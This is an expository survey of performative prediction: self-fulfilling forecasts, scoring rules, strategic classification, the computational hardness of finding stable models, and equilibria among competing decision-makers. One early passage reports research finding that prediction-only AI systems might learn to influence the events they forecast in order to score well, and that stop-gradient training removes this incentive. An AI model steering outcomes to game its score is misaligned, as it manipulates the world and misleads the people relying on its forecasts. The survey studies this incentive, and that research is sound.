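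Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem entirely. For any such rule and any forecast p* that gives every outcome a positive probability, they construct a response f whose only fixed point is p*, but under which another announcement scores higher. They start from a world in which every forecast comes true, so the expert picks the forecast with the highest score. They then pull the true probabilities very slightly towards p*, and the expert still prefers a different forecast. They also prove that, if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied class, the probability that an optimal announcement is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside announcements that rule out some outcome.

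The error is small if the expert has little influence. Suppose f changes at most s times as fast as the announcement. Under the quadratic rule, the error is at most s times the distance from p to an even distribution over all outcomes. In the example, this bound is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075, which is exactly the gap between 80% and 72.5%. If s is below 1, dividing the error bound by 1 − s bounds the distance from p to the fixed point. In the example, this gives 0.1, which is the exact distance.

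For two outcomes, an exponential scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But it rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that can guarantee an arbitrarily small error has this defect. An expert might lose millions for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses with a given s. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, the Euclidean distance between announced and true probabilities averaged 0.10 under the quadratic rule.

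The stop-gradient objective does lead to fixed points. The gradient of S(p, f(p)), like that of PR, has two parts, one from the announcement's accuracy and one from its influence on the event. In the example, these are −0.3 and +0.3 at 80%, so they cancel. The stop-gradient objective treats f(p) as a constant during differentiation, so only the first part remains, as in RGD. This part lowers the announcement towards 70%.

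The equilibria of the oracle game described earlier are also the fixed points, provided both players move at the same time. If the forecaster moves first, the second player replies with f(p), so the forecaster again maximises S(p, f(p)). Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets end up near a fixed point if each trader has little weight. Stable predictions therefore tend to come from forecasters who ignore their influence or have little of it.

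Oesterheld and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems built only to make predictions, which might learn to influence events to score well. Training with the stop-gradient objective removes this incentive, but a developer could bring it back by choosing the training method with the highest total score.

A fixed point can also be a bad outcome. In an example of a bank run, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that the actual probability. If the forecaster keeps replacing the forecast with the probability it produces, any start below 60% leads to 10% and any start above 60% leads to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the bank's survival may depend on the first forecast.

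### Who adapts faster

The definition of performative risk assumes that people have time to respond fully to each model. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), both sides instead learn over time. The agents revise their features at fixed intervals, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update faster or slower than they do.

The side that updates more slowly becomes the leader, which can reverse the usual order of play. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best evade it, so the provider should choose a filter with this in mind. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers should anticipate the filter's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to make the platform raise its prices,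 then logged back on.

They prove that either order of play can emerge from simple learning rules. If PR is convex, a slow decision-maker can approach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads by trying perturbed models. A fast decision-maker that refits by gradient descent between the agents' moves approaches the equilibrium in which the agents lead. Both results assume that the agents learn well enough for their average loss to approach that of the best fixed choice.

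Their linear regression example shows that both sides may prefer the agents to lead. Each agent has one feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across agents, and the outcome is the feature's original value plus noise. Agents want a high prediction and can all shift their feature by up to 2 units. If they shift it by a, the decision-maker's best weight on the feature is 1/(1 + a²), and the average prediction rises by a/(1 + a²).

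| | Decision-maker leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents' shift** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight on the feature** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Decision-maker's loss, excluding noise** | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| **Agents' gain in prediction** | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the decision-maker leads, the agents take the weight on the feature as given and shift as far as they can. They shift less when they lead, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker reduce that weight.

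The weight 0.2 is both the only stable model and the performatively optimal one, so neither stability nor optimality leads to the outcome that both sides prefer. The weight 0.5 is best for the data the decision-maker sees, so refitting leaves it unchanged. But it is not performatively stable, because agents who had time to respond to it would shift by 2 instead of 1.

This outcome requires the agents to act together. At a weight of 0.5, any individual would gain by shifting further, since one person hardly affects the fitted model. Coordination is plausible for drivers who log off together, but much less so for loan applicants who don't know each other.

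Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead in a logistic regression where only people with negative labels change their features. In their simulations, the advantage disappeared when agents could change their features only a little or when most people had positive labels. They give no general condition for when leading is better, and they assume that the agents cannot choose their speed. If the agents could, and both sides preferred to lead, each side would have a reason to wait for the other, and the two might never interact.

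## How hard is it to compute a stable classifier?

Repeated risk minimisation (RRM) can fail once the performative strength ρ reaches 1, but another method may still find a stable model easily. In the earlier example with squared loss, deploying (θ₁, θ₂) produces data with mean (−θ₂, θ₁). Here ρ = 1, and RRM cycles through four models without getting closer to the stable model (0, 0). If the decision-maker instead deploys the average of the old model and the refitted one, the model goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0.5). Its distance to the stable model is multiplied by about 0.707 each round and falls below 1% of its initial value after 14 rounds.

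Averaging can also work for much stronger responses. If the data's mean is three times as far out (ρ = 3), a decision-maker who moves a tenth of the way to each refitted model still shrinks the distance to the stable point to 0.949 times its previous value each round.

The failure of RRM therefore left open whether some cleverer method always works. Anagnostides and colleagues answered this in a January 2026 paper, later presented at ICML. They proved that for ρ only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

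### Approximate stability and PPAD

The result concerns approximate stability, because a computer generally cannot write down an exactly stable model. One measure is the first-order error introduced earlier, the largest value of ⟨∇₂DPR(θ, θ), θ − φ⟩ over all φ in Θ. Another is the refit gap ‖θ − G(θ)‖, the distance one full refit would move the model. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a first-order error of δ implies a refit gap of at most √(δ/γ), and that a small refit gap implies a proportionally small first-order error. An algorithm that is efficient for one measure is therefore efficient for the other, meaning that its running time grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

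A stable model must exist under the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. NP-hardness, the best-known notion of difficulty, is therefore a poor fit, because it usually concerns questions whose answer may be no, such as whether a schedule without clashes exists. The class PPAD covers problems where a solution must exist because a certain kind of path has to end somewhere.

A colouring puzzle illustrates such a path. We divide a large triangle into many small ones and give every corner of a small triangle one of three colours. The large triangle's three corners must have different colours, and small-triangle corners along each of its sides may use only the colours of that side's two ends. Sperner's lemma guarantees that at least one small triangle has all three colours.

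To find a small triangle with all three colours, we call an edge a door if its ends have colours 1 and 2. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one door, and every other small triangle has two or none. We can enter the large triangle through a door on its boundary and keep walking through new doors until we either leave again or reach a three-coloured triangle, which has no second door. The boundary has an odd number of doors, so at least one walk must end in a three-coloured triangle.

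The walk may be extremely long, because a short program can specify the colours of a grid with 2⁵⁰ points along each side, which contains about 10³⁰ small triangles. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for all problems in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. The colouring puzzle and the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game are both PPAD-complete.

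### Encoding other problems as stability problems

To prove hardness, Anagnostides and colleagues start with a problem already known to be hard and construct a population whose stable models solve it. They use the loss

ℓ(z; θ) = ½‖θ‖² − θ·z,

and place all the data at z = g(θ). The gradient of this loss is θ − z, as it is for the squared loss, so β = γ = 1 and ρ is the Lipschitz constant of g. Random data would make the problem no easier, since only their mean affects the choice of model.

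The problem to encode is a variational inequality. Given a function F that assigns a vector to each point of Θ, the task is to find a θ with

⟨F(θ), φ − θ⟩ ≥ 0 for every φ in Θ.

If we set g(θ) = θ − F(θ), the gradient at θ on the data θ induces is θ − g(θ) = F(θ). The fixed-point condition for RGD is then the variational inequality, so the stable models are the solutions to that inequality.

If F has Lipschitz constant K, this construction only guarantees that ρ is at most 1 + K. To bring ρ closer to 1, Anagnostides and colleagues damp the response by using g(θ) = θ − λF(θ) with a small λ > 0. The exact solutions stay the same, and ρ is now at most 1 + λK. However, the gradient also shrinks by a factor of λ, so a model with first-order error δ solves the original inequality only to within δ/λ. If the original inequality is hard to solve to within δ₀, we need λ = δ/δ₀, which gives

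ρ ≤ 1 + Kδ/δ₀.

*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) uses the same technique to show that fixed points are no easier to find when a map's Lipschitz constant is barely above 1.

The main theorem applies this to inequalities on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ where F(θ) = Aθ + b for a matrix A and a vector b. Earlier work had shown that solving these is PPAD-complete even for a constant error. The resulting response g is also affine, and finding a model with first-order error δ is PPAD-hard for ρ up to 1 + δ/δ₀, where δ₀ is about 0.0147. For δ = 0.001, this bound is about 1.068. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that finding a first-order stable model is in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

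The difficulty becomes clear if we read each parameter θᵢ as the probability that player i in a game chooses action 1 rather than 0. Let Fᵢ(θ) be what the player would lose by choosing 1 instead of 0. The variational inequality requires θᵢ = 1 if Fᵢ is negative and θᵢ = 0 if Fᵢ is positive, and allows any value if Fᵢ is zero. This is the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium. The players here are the model's parameters, so this game differs from the one between a decision-maker and the people it classifies.

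For matching pennies, we can take F(θ) = (½ − θ₂, θ₁ − ½), and the only stable model is (½, ½). With λ = 0.1, ρ is about 1.005, and RRM spirals slowly away from it. Averaging with the old model does not help here, because any partial step also moves farther from the stable model.

This small example is still easy, since we can find the stable model by solving the linear equations θ = g(θ). With many parameters, some may be at 0 or 1 in the stable model, and we do not know which. Each of the d parameters can be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³ for d = 50. Each combination is easy to check, but PPAD-hardness makes it unlikely that any method can always avoid checking a vast number of them.

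### How many refits it takes

PPAD-hardness applies even to a decision-maker who knows exactly how people respond. An organisation that does not know this has to deploy models to find out, and Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of refits. This bound does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD.

The bound comes from a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis about finding approximate fixed points of a function T from the cube to itself. Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, gives the details. For an error δ₀ below 0.1 and at least three dimensions, any algorithm that only evaluates T needs, in the worst case, at least

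(c(1/δ₀ − 10)M)ᵈ⁻²

evaluations. M is the Lipschitz constant of T(θ) − θ, and c is a constant that is at least 10⁻⁵. To encode T, Anagnostides and colleagues use the response g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). One refit then reveals exactly as much as one evaluation of T, so the number of refits must also grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

For d = 12, M = 2 and δ₀ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 10¹³ refits. With the proven value of c, the bound is uninformative for crude approximations, because the expression in brackets is below 1 unless δ₀ is tiny. Hirsch and colleagues conjecture that c can be close to 1. If so, an error of 0.05 would already require about 10¹³ refits. Their theorem measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, and converting this to Euclidean distance can multiply ρ − 1 by up to √d.

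If the response is affine and there is no sampling error, d + 1 deployments are enough to learn it completely, but computing a stable model from it is still PPAD-hard. The query bound uses more complicated responses, for which even unlimited computing power cannot make up for too few deployments.

### Efficient methods at ρ = 1 and just above

If ρ is at most 1, refitting a model θ produces a model G(θ) that is at least as close to a stable model θ* as θ is. The stable model therefore lies on G(θ)'s side of the plane halfway between θ and G(θ), and the decision-maker can rule out everything on the other side. The ellipsoid algorithm repeats this step, each time testing the centre of an ellipsoid that contains the remaining candidates.

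Anagnostides and colleagues use this approach to find approximately stable models in time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) for every ρ up to 1. Unlike RRM, the method does not slow down as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.9999, the convergence bound for RRM takes 46,050 rounds to fall to 1% of the initial distance.

When ρ = 1, an approximately stable model may be far from any exactly stable one. *End of Potential Line* (2018) reports an exponential lower bound for getting close to an exact fixed point in this case, although finding a point with a small refit gap is easy.

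For ρ slightly above 1, Diakonikolas analyses a version of Halpern iteration, which pulls each refitted model back towards the starting model θ₀:

θₖ₊₁ = λθ₀ + (1 − λ)G(θₖ).

Each update is at most (1 − λ)ρ times as long as the previous one, so the updates shrink to zero if ρ < 1/(1 − λ). The limit θ satisfies θ = λθ₀ + (1 − λ)G(θ), so its refit gap is λ/(1 − λ) times its distance from θ₀. If Θ has diameter D, then for any ρ below 1 + δ/D we can choose λ so that the updates converge and the gap is below δ. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ and does not depend on the dimension.

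An efficient method cannot take ρ further above 1 than this, except by constants and factors that depend on the dimension, because PPAD-hardness also begins at a value of ρ − 1 proportional to δ.

All of these results rely on Euclidean distance. When distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model to very high precision can be as hard as solving simple stochastic games, even when every refit brings models closer together. In these games, two players and chance move a token around a graph, and Anagnostides and colleagues consider the games' complexity a major open problem.

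### Sets of models other than a cube

Earlier hardness proofs mostly took Θ to be a cube, which limits each parameter separately. In machine learning, it is more common to limit the length of the parameter vector, which makes Θ a ball. Anagnostides and colleagues extend their proof to every convex set that contains a small ball and lies inside a larger one.

The proof reuses the coloured triangle puzzle, placing an equilateral triangle inside Θ. Each colour corresponds to an arrow that points into the triangle, perpendicular to one of its sides, and the three arrows add up to zero. The value of F at a point is the average of the arrows for several nearby grid points. If a colour is missing among those grid points, the remaining arrows cannot cancel, and their average gives a direction in which the variational inequality fails. A solution to the inequality can therefore occur only where all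 three colours meet, and finding such a place solves the puzzle.

The hardness result holds even with two parameters, but only if the required error is exponentially small. If a moderate error is acceptable, a decision-maker could test a fine grid of models. RRM easily reaches an exponentially small error when ρ is well below 1, because each round adds a fixed fraction of a correct digit.

### Randomising between models

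These hardness results all concern a single stable model. If the loss is convex, an approximately stable mixture of models exists for any distribution map, and Farina and Perdomo show in their paper on online algorithms that such a mixture is easy to compute.

A no-regret algorithm can compute an approximately stable mixture of models. In each round, it chooses a model before seeing that round's loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and this regret must grow more slowly than T. This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model, so it also holds when a population responds to the model. Choosing uniformly at random among the T models gives a mixture that is stable to within regret/T, on average over the samples. For gradient descent on a convex loss with gradients no longer than M, the error is at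 most 1.5MD/√T, whatever the value of ρ.

In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo greatly reduce the number of models the decision-maker has to try. The method works as follows:

- Deploy a model θₜ and estimate the average gradient vₜ on its data. For a convex loss, a rival φ can beat θₜ on these data only if ⟨vₜ, θₜ − φ⟩ is positive, so discard all models for which it is negative.
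- Choose the next model from near the middle of the remaining region and repeat, until the region is so small that no rival can beat every deployed model by more than a small margin.
- Compute weights for the deployed models so that no rival does noticeably better than the mixture as a whole. The minimax theorem guarantees that such weights exist, and this step needs no further deployments.

This takes about d·log(1/δ) deployments. For d = 10 and δ = 0.001, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 70 deployments, compared with a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo also prove that for δ below 1/d, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in d.

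The mixture's mean is a single model, and for ρ ≤ 1 it is stable to within the same error. This gives the first method for finding a stable model from finite samples at ρ = 1. To see why the condition on ρ matters, suppose the mixture satisfies the first-order condition on average to within α, and write θ̄ for its mean. The excess loss of θ̄ on its own data is then at most

α + ½γ(ρ − 1)(E‖θ − G(θ̄)‖² + E‖θ − θ̄‖²).

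When ρ ≤ 1, the second term cannot be positive. When ρ > 1, it is at most 0.75γ(ρ − 1)D², so the mean is still nearly stable if ρ is close enough to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also used the mean of a mixture, but their bound on the refit gap grows with the fourth root of ρ − 1. The inequality above implies a bound that grows with the square root, which narrows a gap they had left open between their method and Halpern iteration.

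When ρ is well above 1, the mean of a stable mixture can be far from stable. In a constructed example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is 3θ, and the loss is squared error. Both −1 and 1 are stable. A mixture that uses 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4 is also stable. Its mean, 0.5, is not stable, because it produces the outcome 1.5, which θ = 1 predicts better.

Farina and Perdomo argue that mixtures suit applications such as predicting which students will drop out, where each student responds to the prediction they actually receive. But two students with identical records may receive different predictions because of a random draw, which a school could find hard to defend.

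### Strategic classification

The populations in the hardness proofs can respond in almost any way. In strategic classification, people respond only in ways that are worth the effort or expense to them, so the general results do not automatically apply. Anagnostides and colleagues prove two separate results for this setting.

The first concerns local performative optima, not stable classifiers. The population is finite, and a classifier is locally optimal if changing its decision for any single set of features would not increase accuracy after people have responded. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that finding the global optimum is NP-hard.

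Finding a local optimum is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems in which every solution has a score and a list of neighbours, and the task is to find a solution that has no neighbour with a better score. Such a solution always exists because the set of solutions is finite, so a search that keeps moving to a better neighbour must eventually stop. But the search may take exponentially many steps, and researchers do not expect to find an efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in the class.

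The proof encodes a problem called local max-cut. Its input is a network whose links have weights, and the task is to divide the nodes into two sets so that moving any one node to the other set does not increase the total weight of the links between the sets. Each node v becomes a group of unqualified people whose size is the total weight of v's links. Each link of weight w becomes a qualified group of size 2w and an unqualified group of size 2w + 1.

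Acceptance gives a person a payoff of 1. Qualified people can take on the features of either node's group, which reduces their payoff by 0.8, and unqualified people can imitate the qualified ones for the same loss. Accepting the qualified group's own features therefore lets in slightly more unqualified than qualified people, so the decision-maker accepts only node features. Accepting a node then changes the number of correct decisions by the same amount as moving that node changes the weight between the two groups.

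In a constructed network with nodes a, b and c, the link ab has weight 3, bc has weight 2 and ac has weight 1. Accepting b's features lets in 5 unqualified people and 10 qualified ones, a net gain of 5, which equals the total weight of b's links. Accepting a as well would let in 4 more unqualified people but only 2 more qualified ones. Accepting c instead of a, along with b, would let in 3 more unqualified people and 2 more qualified ones. Either addition would reduce the net gain, as would rejecting b, so accepting only b is locally optimal.

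However, it is not stable. The two qualified people from the link ac have not moved, so on the current data the decision-maker would do better to accept them where they are. Unqualified people would then imitate them. The PLS-hardness of finding a local optimum therefore does not imply that stable classifiers are hard to find.

The second result does concern stability, but in a modified game where the decision-maker also sets the costs, for instance through audits and penalties. The decision-maker chooses from a list of classifiers, each with its own cost function, and the agents choose from a list of ways to change their features. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable point of this game is PPAD-hard. They encode an arbitrary two-player game with payoffs of 0 or 1 into it, using the classifiers' decisions for one player's payoffs and the costs for the other's.

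The stable point here is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both sides may randomise, so it need not be a single classifier that retraining would leave unchanged. It also differs from Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, which are easy to find. In their setting, the population responds to the model that has been drawn from the mixture, while the agents in this game know only the probability of each classifier being drawn.

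It is not yet known how hard it is to find a stable classifier in ordinary strategic classification, where the decision-maker does not control the costs. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that the problem may be easier in this setting because of the game's special payoffs. However, a stable classifier may not exist here, as earlier examples showed, so even deciding whether there is one could be hard.

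### Hard instances and real populations

Under standard assumptions, the hardness results rule out a method that quickly finds a stable model for every population with ρ above 1. The query bound also applies to an organisation's own retraining, so for some populations no updating rule based on refits can settle on a nearly stable model within a realistic number of rounds, however much data each round provides.

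A stronger penalty on the parameters would bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Retraining would then converge to a model that reflects the penalty more than the population.

None of this shows that a particular bank's problem is hard. In an earlier example with ρ = 5, RRM reached the stable model in one round because the average of the data did not change. Diakonikolas identifies a broader class of tractable problems, in which refitting may increase the distance between two models by a factor of up to 1.4, but the permitted increase shrinks as both models approach stability. The number of rounds needed is then proportional to 1/δ. An organisation could investigate whether a real population belongs to this class by comparing refits from different starting models.

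*Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) studies how small random changes affect the difficulty of fixed-point problems. According to Diakonikolas, the exponential query bound still holds after such changes for maps from a Euclidean ball to itself. So a hard population would probably stay hard if people's responses were slightly different. But the original map is artificial, and there is no evidence that borrowers or students respond in a similarly intricate way.

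## What does stability mean when several decision-makers share a population?

A bank's data may change because a rival bank has retrained its credit model. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game among n decision-makers. Decision-maker i chooses a model θᵢ, and its data follow a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on everyone's models.

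The game has two kinds of equilibrium. Write θ* for the models of all decision-makers together, and θ₋ᵢ* for those of everyone except i.

- In a performatively stable equilibrium, each θᵢ* minimises E[ℓᵢ(z; φ)] over φ, for z drawn from Dᵢ(θ*). Each decision-maker holds all the data fixed.
- In a Nash equilibrium among the decision-makers, each θᵢ* minimises E[ℓᵢ(z; φ)] over φ, for z drawn from Dᵢ(φ, θ₋ᵢ*). Each foresees its effect on its own data but holds the others' models fixed.

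Here, only the decision-makers are players in the game, and the population's reaction is part of the rule Dᵢ. In the earlier game between a bank and its applicants, the applicants were also players, and the Nash equilibria matched the stable classifiers. With a single decision-maker, the Nash equilibrium defined here is the performatively optimal model. Kehrenberg and colleagues also call the two equilibria ex-ante and ex-post performative stability, which avoids confusing the two uses of "Nash".

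### Two firms

As a constructed example, suppose that two firms make compatible devices. Firm i makes θᵢ devices at a cost of θᵢ²/2 and sells them at a price zᵢ, so its loss is θᵢ²/2 − θᵢzᵢ. More devices attract more software, which raises what customers will pay:

zᵢ = 1 + 0.2θᵢ + 0.1θⱼ.

If a firm takes its price as given, its best quantity is θᵢ = zᵢ. When both firms choose the same quantity, θ = 1 + 0.3θ, so the stable equilibrium is 1/0.7, or about 1.43 each. A firm that foresees its effect on its own price chooses θᵢ so that 0.6θᵢ = 1 + 0.1θⱼ, which gives a Nash equilibrium of 2 each. If the firms maximise their total profit, each also counts what it adds to the other's revenue, so the condition becomes 0.6θᵢ = 1 + 0.2θⱼ and the joint optimum is 2.5 each.

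| | Quantity per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable equilibrium** | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 2 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| **Joint optimum** | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Retraining moves the firms away from the Nash equilibrium, where each makes 2 devices and the price is 1.60. At that price, a firm that refits to its sales data concludes that it should make 1.6 devices and expects a profit of 1.28. But when both firms do this, the price falls. As they keep retraining, each firm's quantity drops from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.48 and 1.444, and approaches 1.43.

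The joint optimum is also not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its profit from 1.25 to 1.30 by cutting its quantity to 2.08. That would reduce the other firm's profit to 1.15.

### When foresight hurts everyone

Both firms gain from foresight in this example, but that depends on how they affect each other. Suppose the devices are incompatible, so that each firm's output lowers the other's price: zᵢ = 1 + 0.2θᵢ − 0.2θⱼ. Each firm now produces 1 and earns a profit of 0.5 at the stable equilibrium, but produces 1.25 and earns 0.47 at the Nash equilibrium. The stable equilibrium also maximizes the firms' combined profit, because the benefit to its own price that each firm ignores is exactly offset by the harm to its rival, which it also ignores.

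The firms may still not stay there. The table shows A's and B's profits when each firm either retrains or foresees its effect on its own price.

| | B retrains | B foresees |
|---|---|---|
| **A retrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.56 |
| **A foresees** | 0.56, 0.41 | 0.47, 0.47 |

Each firm does better with foresight whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither had it. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare with the joint optimum. These examples show that neither equilibrium is always better for the firms.

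### Existence, uniqueness and retraining

Narang and colleagues generalise the single-player contraction condition. Let εᵢ be the sensitivity of decision-maker i's data to a change in everyone's models, and βᵢ the smoothness of its loss. The constant γ now measures strong monotonicity, which extends strong convexity to games. If each loss depends only on the decision-maker's own model, it is enough that every expected loss is γ-strongly convex. The performative strength becomes

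ρ = √(Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γ)²).

If ρ < 1, exactly one stable equilibrium exists, and each round in which everyone retrains multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Gradient steps, including those estimated from samples, also converge when ρ < 1. For the makers of compatible devices, ρ is about 0.32, and each round of retraining actually multiplies the distance by 0.3.

Retraining can diverge even when each decision-maker has only a weak influence on the population, because the influences add up. Suppose n navigation apps forecast the same trip, and each extra minute that any app predicts shortens the trip by 0.1 minutes. Then ρ = 0.1n. One app would converge almost at once, but eleven apps that retrain together diverge. If the apps instead divide a fixed number of drivers among them, each app's influence shrinks as n grows, so the number of apps need not matter.

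Narang and colleagues need stronger assumptions for a Nash equilibrium. They prove that exactly one exists if ρ < 1/2 and the effects of the models on the data satisfy a monotonicity condition. With one player, the monotonicity condition is the mixture dominance condition of Miller and colleagues.

They also bound the distance between the two equilibria. If moving a data point by one unit changes decision-maker i's loss by at most Lᵢ, the distance is at most

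√(Σᵢ Lᵢ²εᵢ²) / (γ(1 − ρ)).

The paper states the Lipschitz condition for changes in the model, but the proof requires it for changes in the data. If neither maker of compatible devices can produce more than 2, then Lᵢ = 2 and the bound on the distance is 0.92, while the actual distance is 0.81.

### Learning a Nash equilibrium

Narang and colleagues compare methods for finding the Nash equilibrium. The simplest uses random perturbations, as in the single-player case. With d parameters in total, it requires on the order of d²/s² rounds to reach an expected squared distance s from the equilibrium.

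A faster method assumes that the data shift linearly with the models. In each round, each decision-maker collects one sample at the current models and another after small random changes to them. It estimates the shift from the difference between the samples and uses that estimate to correct its gradient step. This takes on the order of d/s rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 2,200 rounds for 22 parameters and s = 0.01, instead of about 4.8 million.

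Narang and colleagues tested these methods on simulated price competition between Uber and Lyft, using ride data from 11 locations in Boston. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms' combined welfare (essentially their revenue) was about 87% of the joint optimum in every price range. At the stable equilibrium, the share was lower and fell as the base price rose. A firm charges too much when it ignores how its price reduces demand. Lyft, the smaller firm, gained more than Uber from accounting for this effect.

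In a further comparison, some firms knew their own effect on demand but ignored their rival's. Both firms then earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. But when at least one firm ignored all effects, at least one firm earned more than at the Nash equilibrium, so accounting for these effects again did not benefit everyone.

The ride data are real, but Narang and colleagues assumed that a 50% price increase would cost a firm 75% of its demand and that half of those customers would switch to the rival. The welfare figures leave out the passengers.

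### Penalties that change the equilibrium

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, object that firms cannot check whether ρ < 1 because they do not know how their data will respond. Their algorithm estimates the sensitivity during retraining from changes in the average gradients. If the estimate is too high for convergence, the algorithm adds a quadratic penalty on large decisions to every player's loss.

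The penalty makes retraining converge, but to an equilibrium of a different game. In one experiment, two platforms predicted outcomes that reacted to their predictions. The new algorithm had a total error of 0.0272, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for ordinary retraining. Its error was the same in all four settings, although the strength of the response varied fourfold, which suggests that the penalty kept the models so close to zero that the data hardly reacted.

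Another experiment simulates 28 oil-exporting countries that adjust their exports. In the setting with the weakest response, total revenue was $618 billion with the new algorithm and $85 billion with ordinary retraining. Zhong and colleagues present this as better performance, but a penalty on changing exports can raise revenue by restraining everyone, because competing exporters tend to produce more than is good for them as a group. If one country alone dropped the penalty, it might well do better, and then the outcome would not be stable in the original game.

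### Shared constraints

Decision-makers may also share a limit, such as the capacity of a road or a market, so what one can do depends on what the others do. Yan and Cao (2024), in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, give conditions under which each kind of equilibrium exists and is unique, and a bound on the distance between the two. They describe this bound as the first of its kind, though Narang and colleagues had already given one for games without shared constraints.

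For n identical firms that all affect the data equally, Yan and Cao state that the distance is at most

Lε/(γ − βε),

where L again limits how much the loss changes with the data. Their theorem actually has √n·βε in place of βε. The argument of Narang and colleagues removes the extra factor, at least for the equilibria described next.

The uniqueness claim also needs a qualification when firms share a constraint. Suppose the two makers of compatible devices share a supply of parts that is enough for only 2 devices in total. If each makes 1, both would like to make more at current prices, but neither can. The same is true if one makes 0.8 and the other 1.2. Every split in which each firm makes between 2/3 and 4/3 is a stable equilibrium under Yan and Cao's definition, even though the example meets their conditions for uniqueness. If we also require both firms to put the same value on an extra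 part, only the even split remains.

Yan and Cao's algorithm searches for an equilibrium of this kind, because the firms agree on a common penalty for breaking the limit. Each firm communicates only with its neighbours and estimates what the others are doing. After T rounds, the total excess loss and the total violation of the limit are both at most of order T^(3/4). The bounds on their averages per round therefore shrink like T^(−1/4), so guaranteeing a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

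In one simulation, five firms sold one product in three markets with limited capacity. At three strengths of response, the algorithm ended within about 10% of the Nash equilibrium, and total revenue was close to the Nash level. A stronger response widened the gap. So when responses are moderate, firms may lose little by simply retraining.

### From stability to chaos

Forecasters may fail to reach a stable equilibrium, even a unique and optimal one, if too many of them react at once. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasters who predict the same outcome by linear regression, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Forecaster i's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction with strength λᵢ. Let Λ be the sum of these strengths.

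If no feature is redundant, this game has exactly one stable equilibrium, which minimises the total squared error. All the forecasters use the same model at this equilibrium. If they all changed it together, the full gradient of each one's error would be 1 + Λ times the gradient with the data held fixed. The data's reaction changes only the gradient's length, so both gradients are zero at the same model.

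The forecasters learn by multiplying each weight by an exponential factor that shrinks as the gradient for that weight grows, and then rescaling the weights. Under some technical conditions, they converge if the learning rate η is small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed η, the process becomes chaotic once Λ is large enough, even with two features. The proof excludes the case where the two stable weights approach 1/2. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating.

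In their simulation with two features, all forecasters start from the same model. If p is the weight on the first feature, one update is

p → p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(a(p − 0.7))), with a = 20η(1 + Λ).

The stable value is 0.7. Near it, each update multiplies the forecasters' distance from 0.7 by about 1 − 0.21a, so they return to 0.7 only if a is below about 9.5. With η = 0.05 and λᵢ = 1 for everyone, eight forecasters converge to 0.7 if they start close to it, but nine do not. Piliouras and Yu observed chaos at Λ = 14, where a = 15. Halving the learning rate there would make 0.7 attracting again. Full retraining is more fragile, because it multiplies the distance by −Λ and so fails once Λ reaches 1.

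### Randomising together

Farina and Perdomo, in their paper on online algorithms, extend their result on mixtures to several decision-makers without conditions on the strength of the response. Suppose each decision-maker runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds. They then pick one of these rounds at random, and everyone redeploys the model they used in that round. The resulting joint mixture is stable for each decision-maker to within its regret divided by T.

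Rivals would have to coordinate to pick the same round. If they picked independently, they could end up with a combination of models that they had never deployed together, and the guarantee would not apply. Even without a joint draw, the result describes the T rounds already completed.

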